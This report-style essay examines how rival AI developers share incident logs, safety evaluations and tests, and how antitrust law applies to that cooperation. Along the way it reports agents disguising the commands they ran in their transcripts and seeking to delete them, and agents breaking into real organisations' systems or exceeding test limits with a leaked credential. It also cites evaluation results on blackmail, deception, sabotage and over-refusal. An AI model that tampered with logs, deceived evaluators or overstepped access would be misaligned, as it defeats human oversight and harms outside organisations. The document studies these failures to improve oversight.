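| Agent transcripts | About 1,300, with each agent's actions and written reasoning | Small parts of most transcripts, the exact time of each action, and some true actions that agents had disguised |
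| The main model involved | No access, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it | How it would behave if they repeated the test |
| OpenAI's internal systems | Data that staff supplied on request | Anything that neither side thought to look for |

The investigators tested how complete the records were by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could check this only because they had two separate records of the same events.

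Tampering with the records was more troubling than gaps in them. In more than 7% of the transcripts, the agent had at least once made the record show a different command from the one it ran. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment. But many agents also wanted to edit or delete their transcripts afterwards, and METR could not rule out that some succeeded. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it.

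An append-only log with its root stored outside OpenAI would have revealed later edits but not the disguised commands, which were false from the start. To catch those, a developer needs a second record from a system the agent can't control, such as the server that receives the command.

A selective record misled the investigators at first. They had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in, and they thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of a project. On their last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, covering nearly all the agents that had used the board, and learned that PHASEONE was an agent that organised much of the work. Developers that exchange only the records they consider relevant could make the same kind of mistake and never discover it.

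Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged 3 million, one person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 25 years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including missing a large amount of data for a chart. The same model had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading account of what other agents had done. Having models from several developers read the same records would be a better check, if the developer under investigation allowed it.

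OpenAI also set the terms of METR's investigation, which did not cover the company's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and so could not check its claims. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, though METR says it left out nothing important to the conclusions without telling readers. METR took no fee, but it admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its wording.

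A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the access and editorial freedom that air-crash investigators have. METR has proposed broader inquiries that would trace bad behaviour to particular training runs. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For a voluntary arrangement during a crisis, the investigators had more access than the critics' complaints suggest. OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps.

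### Why developers don't pool raw logs

OpenAI's records came from internal tests, so they presumably contained little about its customers. Logs of everyday use are full of personal information. If someone asks an agent to sort their email, the log may include messages from people who never agreed to the product's terms. A developer that sent such a log to a common store would need a legal basis for sharing those people's data as well as the customer's.

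Trade secrets are an even harder problem for rivals. OpenAI let METR publish at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some figures to protect its intellectual property, even though the attack was already public. A company that sets such limits is unlikely to send competitors a thousand full transcripts. A common store would also give members each other's written reasoning, which is excellent material for training another model and which they accuse Chinese developers of taking.

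The May brief warns that companies share less when they expect penalties, lawsuits or lost business. A detailed log could help a victim prove negligence, and a regulator might treat a notice to other developers as evidence that the sender should have filed a formal report. The Forum therefore wants laws ensuring that taking part in an exchange does not trigger a duty to report. GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which protect companies from some penalties if they report early and honestly, much as American aviation protects staff who report their own mistakes. These protections should be limited, because a company could otherwise escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it promptly.

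A shared store of records would attract thieves, including AI agents. In July the agents had a motive to alter the records and reached some of the systems that held them. Anyone who broke into a shared store could use any access keys in the logs that still worked, and an agent that altered the records could damage several companies' evidence at once.

Even willing developers would struggle to combine their records. The METR team had to reconstruct the times of individual actions within one company's transcripts, and used 20 exact times from OpenAI to check the method. Combining two companies' records would also require reconciling different clocks, names and definitions. SpanForge's *RFC-0001* (2025) says that every vendor invents its own structure for agent records. SpanForge is a small project promoting its own alternative, so its claim is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the lack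 of any legal standard for recording an agent's session.

### Smaller records and common fields

Developers can avoid some of these problems by sharing less. A summary can describe an agent's behaviour without including the user's text or the model's reasoning. But the sender may leave out important details, as OpenAI did in its first selection of transcripts. Developers can also keep the full record and give investigators temporary access to it. The investigators visit, read what they need and publish their findings, as METR did, but they can't search several companies' logs together.

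Common fields would make both methods more useful. The most detailed proposal for these is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft from August 2026 by the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) credits the draft to contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and others, but doesn't name OpenAI, Anthropic or Google among them.

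Under the draft, members would report unauthorised access to outside systems, leaks of confidential information and certain near misses. They would have to report even if the agent believed that its target was a simulation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the evidence they would preserve:

- the prompts
- traces of the agent's work and its tool calls
- the identities, permissions and credentials that the agent used

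Members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish the basic facts within 30 days when appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90. Spreading the reports out addresses the Forum's objection that early deadlines produce unreliable accounts of the cause. The schedule also seems achievable, since OpenAI issued its first public notice on 21 July, explained the incident at a security conference 15 days later and published its technical report after 36 days.

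SAFE's weakest point is the lack of a safe harbour. Its organisers hope AI companies will adopt the computer security industry's practice of sharing information about attacks. That practice, like the Forum's notices about copying, mostly concerns attacks by outsiders, whereas SAFE would ask companies to report what their own agents did.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduces another tool, FLARE-AI. This free software lets outsiders start the process by submitting one report about a flaw, which it sends to every organisation that needs it. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on four companies' models would fill in one form instead of four. At its release in July, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

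As of late 2026, frontier developers are not publicly known to have adopted a common format for exchanging agents' incident records. The closest standard in use is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software monitoring, whose contributors have drafted field names for model calls and agents' actions. Coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI can export some data through it, which helps customers monitor their own use. OpenTelemetry doesn't specify what counts as an incident, which evidence a developer must keep, or who may read that evidence.

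## Safety evaluation across rival AI developers

Developers already pool safety evaluation more than logging or compute accounting. Government institutes and independent evaluators test models from several companies, and in the summer of 2025 two rivals tested each other's models.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests that Anthropic ran on OpenAI's models in June and early July 2025. A companion paper (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's Claude models. The companies showed each other their results before publishing both papers on 27 August.

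The companies tested models that were already on sale, so neither had to hand over an unreleased one. Each reached the other's models through the API that outside developers use, and each relaxed some of the external safety filters that would have blocked the tests. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning and quotes some of it, but Anthropic could not read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it left out tests that depend on reading it.

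| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Subjects | Help with crimes, flattery, whistleblowing, blackmail, hidden sabotage | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, factual errors, deception |
| Best result | o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better on most tests | Claude slightly beat o3 at keeping to its instructions when users pushed against them |
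| Worst result | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users plan serious crimes | Claude refused up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy |

In Anthropic's largest test, a version of Claude played the user in conversations with the model being tested, inventing situations from 250 starting prompts. A second copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually with no indication of which model they came from. Each model's scores were based on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. In a separate scenario adapted for OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 used blackmail in 9% of trials and o4-mini in 1%.

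OpenAI tested for deception in 13 simulated workplaces that it had designed with Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. In one of them, OpenAI checked whether an agent given an impossible programming task would claim to have finished it. OpenAI ran each task 100 times. o3 and Sonnet 4 deceived least often, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hardly differed overall.

OpenAI already knew about most of the problems that Anthropic found. It says the findings on misuse broadly matched its own priorities and that it was already working on flattery. Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and of strange, quasi-spiritual conversations were newer to OpenAI. OpenAI's paper highlights Claude's tendency to refuse factual questions, a weakness that Anthropic's paper doesn't report.

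Each company's paper makes the other's models look too cautious. In Anthropic's tests, o3 refused without good reason in about 4% of conversations and Sonnet 4 in less than 1%. But Anthropic measured refusals in tense simulated situations, while OpenAI asked for obscure facts and did not let the models search the web. A customer who read only one paper could easily choose the wrong model for their purpose.

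Both companies warn against precise comparisons. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the tools in about 6% of conversations. Claude did much better than OpenAI's models on a test of secret sabotage, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to software that discarded the models' hidden reasoning between steps. OpenAI's automatic grader marked some of Claude's more nuanced refusals as failures. After reading the answers, staff concluded that these errors explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage on one jailbreak test.

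Using Claude to judge its competitors is another reason to doubt the results. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic itself warned in November 2026 that AI judges may prefer models from their own developer. Hiding the models' names reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a judge might recognise a model by its style. Still, the results don't look self-serving, since each company reported tests on which its rival did better.

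The two companies drew different conclusions about how much work the exercise took. OpenAI found its tests straightforward to run and thought more standard software would make them easier still. Bowman and colleagues found that the exercise took a lot of organising and required knowledge of unfamiliar models, and they expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. The work would grow quickly with more participants. If five developers tested one another, they would need 20 evaluations, whereas a shared evaluator could cover the same models with five.

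Rivals can also withdraw access. Soon after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The two companies don't appear to have published a second round. Musk's later call for rivals to test one another suggests the practice had not become routine.

### Evaluators with several clients

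An evaluator that serves many developers can write a test once and use it on all their models. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1, a set of software tasks that it also uses for other developers' models. Skilled people have done many of the tasks, and METR uses their completion times to estimate the length of task a model can handle. It doesn't have to pay them again for each new client. But the evaluator still has to prepare separately for each model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide to its software along with the model.

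Some outside evaluators test models from more than one developer. A 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute lists nine outside organisations that tested GPT-5. Two of them, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, also tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo reuses methods for checking whether models deceive people or recognise that they are being tested. The British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation focused their GPT-5 tests on hacking, biology and chemistry. Google and xAI said they used outside evaluators but didn't name them.

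Developers gave these evaluators different amounts of access. The longest continuous access before a release was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five at Google and more than five at xAI. OpenAI and xAI provided versions of their models without the usual safety training, which makes it easier to find out what a model can do. Google switched off the filters around Gemini but apparently gave evaluators the model with its safety training intact. These figures come largely from the companies' own answers to the survey.

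The evaluators also differ in who pays them. Taxpayers fund the two government institutes. Google said in the survey that it pays outside evaluators for their time. OpenAI has said that it offers its assessors money or free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the results.

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. But KNKX's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR as admitting that free use of models and access to unreleased ones give it a reason to keep relations with the companies "cordial". METR also works in a building that hosts some AI companies' staff, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies. An evaluator with several clients depends less on any one of them, but no other client can provide access to a particular company's unreleased model.

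Developers usually control what the public learns about pre-release tests. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that anyone who independently tests a released model can publish without permission. OpenAI makes the final decision on what its own release report says about an evaluator's work.

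Evaluators also have little control over the schedule. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but SecureBio got only four. SecureBio reported this publicly because it follows AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted for disclosing their working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

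AEF-1 is a form of pooling among evaluators that takes little extra work, because they only have to answer the same questions. It lets readers see that a test was rushed, but it can't make a developer wait. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told KNKX that the companies have all the bargaining power and that only a legal requirement would change this. Developers are also helping to write the rules for the evaluators who test them. In May, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommended test designs that the company hopes will influence emerging standards.

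### Embedded evaluators

A test just before release reveals little about what a model did during training or inside the company. Embedded evaluators can look for problems during those earlier stages. Anthropic announced the first partnership of this kind in September 2026 with Accenture, a consulting firm whose evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and neither firm's press release mentioned this possible conflict of interest, according to KNKX.

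Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same level of access on 12 September. OpenAI had already tried a smaller version. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the computers OpenAI gave them never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not independently reveal where it had done so.

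Developers worry that embedded evaluators could carry their secrets to rivals, which makes embedded work harder to pool than an ordinary test. A biology question is equally useful at every company, but someone who has spent months reading OpenAI's code will still remember it when they start work at Anthropic. The evaluation organization could assign a separate team to each client or make staff wait between clients, but it would then need more people, which would reduce the savings from pooling.

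On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. The descriptions in thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) differ widely in scope:

| Evaluator | Work | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months looking for signs that models secretly work against OpenAI, and checking whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI agrees the models, periods and questions, and selects which staff Apollo may interview |
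| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Covers one run, while a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, is still under negotiation |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models during training and helps to correct unwanted behaviour | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

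Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second study, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, of how test results affect decisions to release a model. This could be the most useful of these projects for outsiders, because a company can run excellent tests and still ignore the results.

Apollo's terms are better than those of the summer trial in one respect. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or trade secrets, or because providing it is technically impractical, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any deletions affect its conclusions. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI makes the final choice.

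Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that none of this amounts to the access Altman promised. METR had said in October that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that its agreement with METR is narrower than what METR proposed. Thezvi thinks the projects are worthwhile but points out that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that no project checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

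The critics are right about Altman's promise. These projects are temporary and have agreed limits, whereas employees usually keep their access for longer than six weeks. But METR has the important freedom to decide what to look for within the training run, so it could find problems that OpenAI never thought to ask about.

OpenAI's four evaluators mostly study different things, so few of their findings will be checked by a second evaluator. Apollo and METR may overlap when they look for misbehaviour, but nobody else is due to check Transluce's judgement of OpenAI's tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its promise of independent assessment under the White House accord.

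### The dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators inside a company depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on.

In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

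Balesni gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking trade secrets, which he denied. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers wrote in a joint letter that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang warned that the dismissals would make remaining staff afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

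OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information. The breach went beyond what the researchers described in their letter, according to the company's statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and says it forgives mistakes made in good faith. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

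The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI has not published its findings, so outsiders can't judge whether the researchers shared something dangerous or merely embarrassing, and the researchers can't prove OpenAI's motives. Even a justified dismissal would worry other employees if they didn't know which rule their colleagues had broken. Written rules on what staff may show evaluators, and a named person to consult when unsure, would protect both employees and the company.

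The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dispute as an excuse to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed the new agreement with METR six weeks later. Apollo's contract, however, gives OpenAI closer control over conversations with employees and requires follow-up questions about confidential information to go through the company. That should prevent accidental leaks, but it will make it harder for a worried employee to tell an evaluator where to look.

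### One contractor, four developers

In 2026, tests run by a single contractor, Irregular, allowed models from four competing developers to break into real organisations' systems. Irregular is an Israeli company with about 35 employees. It is one of the few that specialise in advanced security tests of AI, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. It was also one of GPT-5's nine outside evaluators, under its earlier name, Pattern Labs.

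The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in an isolated environment, but Irregular's test machines were connected to the internet. The four developers disclosed what had happened at different times:

| Developer | Public disclosure | Its account |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | End of July | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular left the machines online, and Claude models broke into three organisations |
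| OpenAI | 4 August | A misconfiguration gave its models internet access, and one attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target |
| Meta | 5 August | A misconfiguration by Irregular gave its model internet access, and the model exploited a weakness in another company's service |
| Google | 18 September | Gemini inadvertently broke into three companies' systems during tests in May |

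OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular notified it on 29 July, paused the tests and began repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular and promised a full review. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Irregular also said that no issues remained open and that it was preparing a paper on running such tests safely.

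Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular refused in early August to say whether any other clients were affected. After Google's disclosure six weeks later, Irregular confirmed that all four companies' cases were part of the same issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July. The public had therefore spent about seven weeks reading about what looked like separate failures.

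Irregular also said that the incidents involved no sophisticated action by the models. Martin contrasts this with Anthropic's statement that one of its models went to "extensive lengths" to carry out an attack. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a model needs no skill to reach the internet through a connection that someone left open but may show a lot of it once there.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents indicate a problem with a supplier because they shared one cause, a badly configured test environment. If four companies had independently lost control of their models, the incidents would be a warning about the models' abilities. This is mostly right, but the incidents are also evidence about the models, since models from four developers attacked real systems when they had the chance. However, OpenAI and Anthropic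 had told their models that they had no internet access, so those models could have mistaken the targets for part of the exercise.

The incidents are the clearest example of common failure among AI developers, and they show how far one contractor's mistake can spread. They don't prove that a shared contractor is more likely to make a mistake than a developer working alone, because OpenAI's own test environment failed in the attack on Hugging Face. About two months passed between the tests in May and Irregular's warnings. Any of the four clients could have demanded proof that the machines were offline, but each may have assumed that Irregular or another client had checked. Norwegian towns had a similar problem when several owners shared responsibility for one manager.

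Pooling helped once Irregular knew about the problem, because Irregular could search for similar cases across all its clients and repair the environment for everyone. If each developer had hired a different contractor, Anthropic's discovery might not have helped Google at all. A single outside inspection of Irregular's environment before the tests could also have protected all four companies, making it much better value than inspecting a contractor with one client.

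Public disclosure was slow partly because Irregular would not discuss other clients. Contracts could require a shared evaluator to announce any serious fault in its own systems within a few days, without naming clients. Organisations that the models might have attacked could then check their records, and the developers would still have time to investigate their own cases.

Britain's AI Security Institute had a separate failure that summer. It deliberately gave agents internet access but did not clearly tell them what they were allowed to use it for. According to OpenAI, the institute found 19 events in which agents exceeded the limits of a test that began on 25 July. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. The institute noticed the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour.

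In one of the two OpenAI cases, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that a rival developer's agent had left publicly exposed. So agents from different companies can affect one another's tests even when neither developer knows about the other. That could make a model look more capable than it is and spread a security problem from one test to another. A shared evaluator should keep clients' tests apart and cancel every credential before the next test.

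A developer that used both the institute and Irregular would not have had two fully independent safeguards, because both let agents reach the internet, though for different reasons. OpenAI promised to review how outside evaluators handle internet access, credentials, monitoring and emergency stops.

### Who owns a shared test

Developers can also share test questions and let different evaluators run them. MLCommons, the consortium that supplied questions for one of the Gemini enclave trials, released a safety test called AILuminate in December 2024. Experts from universities, civil society and companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia helped design it. The test has about 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of harm, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation. MLCommons released half of them for practice and kept the other half for official tests.

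AILuminate grades models on a five-step scale from "poor" to "excellent", based mainly on how often they give unsafe answers compared with a set of reference models. In the first results, no model was graded excellent. Two Claude models received the second-highest grade, and GPT-4o received the grade below that. These comparisons are fairer than those in the Anthropic–OpenAI exercise because every model faced the same test and neither company ran it.

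The test's first version used single prompts, and Kumari reports that Anthropic warned such tests can miss harm that develops over a conversation. A user can hide the purpose of a request by splitting it into several innocent-looking questions. MLCommons must also either trust the developer not to keep the private prompts or use an enclave, as with any test run through a developer's own interface.

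A more serious dispute over ownership arose with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It measures ability, not safety, but a similar dispute could arise over a safety test. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 with original problems by more than 60 mathematicians, and the best models then solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, and Epoch revised its paper to disclose that OpenAI had funded the work.

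Some of the mathematicians said they hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch should have been more open, but said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around o3's launch. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions and had promised verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them.

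In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and obtained a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's December result. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems, and the public model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested, so the lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated. But because OpenAI had seen so many of the problems, other people had reason to suspect cheating even if the difference was innocent.

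A set of withheld problems can reveal some cheating. Suppose a model solves 25% of 250 problems that its developer has seen, but only 10% of 50 equally difficult problems that the developer has not seen. Chance would be unlikely to produce a gap that large, but it could easily explain the difference if the model solved 20% of the withheld problems. Fifty problems can therefore reveal a large advantage but not a small one. The check is also weaker if the developer has the withheld questions but not the solutions, as in Epoch's arrangement, because the developer's staff could solve some of them.

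A developer that has seen a test's questions can gain an advantage over competitors that haven't, even if it promises not to train on the questions. It can write similar exercises for its model or concentrate its research on the same subjects. In a safety evaluation, this could produce a model that behaves well in the tested situations and badly in slightly different ones.

No single competitor owns AILuminate, so rival developers can accept its results more easily. OpenAI alone paid for FrontierMath, like the member who pays for everyone in Olson's privileged group, but it also received the questions. If several developers shared the cost through an independent body, none would have as strong a claim to see the questions, and the body could publish its funders and access rules before anyone reported a score. The developers would have to keep paying for new questions, because secret questions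 become less useful as models and developers see them.

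## Competition law on cooperation between AI developers

When developers pay for a safety test together, they are making an agreement with competitors, so antitrust law applies. American law can allow most forms of pooling if the members don't share their business plans with each other. It is much stricter about rivals that agree to slow AI development, and by autumn 2026 AI companies were asking the US government for permission to do that.

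### How American courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal law from 1890, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff also has to prove an agreement. A developer may delay its model, and its rivals may notice and do the same, as long as they have no understanding with one another.

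Courts condemn some agreements "per se", without asking whether they did harm in the particular case. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output this way. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks the choice between these tests would decide any case about an agreement to slow AI development.

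The penalties are high enough to make companies cautious. The Justice Department can prosecute companies and their executives for the worst violations, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

A safety motive is not a defence in itself. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against one another on price, claiming that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978 because a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Developers could still argue that joint testing gives customers a better product, since businesses want agents that don't break into other companies' systems. That argument is weaker when the benefit goes mainly to people who aren't customers, as when a test stops a model from helping to build a biological weapon.

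### How a shared provider can connect rivals

Rivals can form an illegal agreement without meeting if a company they all deal with passes information between them. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Suppose two developers tell their shared evaluator they will release models in March. When a third tries to book a test, the evaluator tells it that its rivals are launching in March and advises it to wait until May. If all three know that the evaluator passes on such plans, and they adjust their releases accordingly, a court could infer that they have agreed to coordinate.

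Recent cases of this kind concern prices. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit accusing Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room rates through shared software. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), customers claimed that the hotels gave the software current, confidential data on prices and occupancy, knew their competitors did the same, and largely followed its recommendations. The court held that these claims, if proven, could amount to an illegal agreement. In August 2025 another appeals court had rejected a similar case about casinos in Las Vegas.

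Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reconciles the two rulings by distinguishing software that combines rivals' confidential data from software that processes each client's data separately. The law firm sees no basis for a claim over the second kind. Legal 500 is more cautious, noting that the two groups of customers made different allegations and arguments. Still, the Justice Department made a similar distinction in September 2026, when it proposed a settlement that would stop Pinnacle, a large landlord, from using pricing software that relies on other landlords' sensitive data.

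The legal risk also depends on what kind of information competitors receive. A log-scanning provider that uses one client's records to improve its software for everyone also combines confidential data, but the clients get better detection without learning anything about each other's prices or launch dates. The provider would face more legal risk if it told one client how much another's usage had grown.

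### Four arrangements under American law

The table applies these principles to four ways AI developers might cooperate. No court has yet ruled on any of them, so the last column is a prediction.

| Arrangement | Safer if | More dangerous if | Probable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common test suite | Any developer can use it, and each decides what to do with its score | Members promise not to release models that fail, or keep rivals from taking the test | Rule of reason |
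| Shared evaluator that keeps clients' data apart | Each client gets only its own results | The evaluator reveals release plans, or one client's failure obliges the others to stop | Rule of reason, unless it organises a joint pause |
| Ledger of each developer's compute | An outside body holds the details and members see only old totals | Members see one another's current or planned use | Rule of reason, unless it supports an agreement to limit compute |
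| Agreement to delay releases | A law requires the delay | Developers negotiate the delay themselves | Possibly condemned outright |

A test suite can harm competition if one member controls how the others' products are judged, which would fit the theory of raising rivals' costs. In 1971 an executive at the leading American maker of a boiler safety device used his position on an engineering society's committee to help arrange an official letter implying that a smaller competitor, Hydrolevel, sold an unsafe device. His company's sales staff showed the letter to customers, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable. AI developers could reduce this risk by letting independent experts write the tests and by publishing the reasons for each pass mark.

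A shared evaluator is fairly safe under competition law if it works like an accounting firm with several clients. But in one version of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, each developer signs a contract with the same auditor and promises to pause certain work if any developer's model fails a dangerous-capability test. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that this may work like a joint limit on output, because one company's failure would stop another company's research. He suggests that a court might apply the rule of reason if the auditor is independent and its tests are objective.

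The compute ledger contains the most commercially sensitive information of the four, because training compute is close to a measure of production capacity. Until 2023, American guidance for hospitals offered a rough benchmark for sharing such figures. The agencies would normally not object if an outside body collected the data, the figures were more than three months old, and each statistic combined data from at least five providers, none contributing more than 25%. A ledger of the five largest AI developers might fail that test, because Epoch AI's estimates suggest that OpenAI alone could account for more than a quarter of their compute.

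Dean and Larsen designed their ledger to help slow AI development. If companies adopted it among themselves, a plaintiff could also cite that purpose against them. A government that required the same reports would remove most of the problem.

Agreements to delay releases carry the most antitrust risk. Felstead sees little risk if each developer pauses voluntarily, but considerable risk if they sign a contract to pause. Caps on training compute would carry similar risk because they limit what companies can produce. Holland & Knight advises that a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from joint safety research in which each company sets its own timetable.

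Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to an agreement they would normally condemn outright, for example when they have little experience of that kind of arrangement. Developers could try this argument, but they would have to address the engineers' case. Another awkward precedent is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay fitting the controls to cars. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

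Developers would not violate antitrust law by obeying a law that required them to pause. They may also lobby together for such a law, because American courts protect joint petitions to the government even when the petitioners want less competition.

### Existing routes to legal certainty

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects joint research projects. Courts must judge a qualifying project by the rule of reason. If its members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), anyone who successfully sues over the notified work can recover only their actual losses instead of three times that amount. Members that win in court may also recover their legal fees.

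The act covers experiments, testing, and the exchange of research information, so Felstead thinks it would probably protect joint work on attack methods and benchmarks. Organisations that develop technical standards can also qualify. But the act does not protect agreements that restrict the sale of members' products, or exchanges of information on costs, sales and prices that is not reasonably required for the research. A test suite fits the act well. A compute ledger fits only if members can show that it is necessary for their research, and a joint delay probably doesn't fit.

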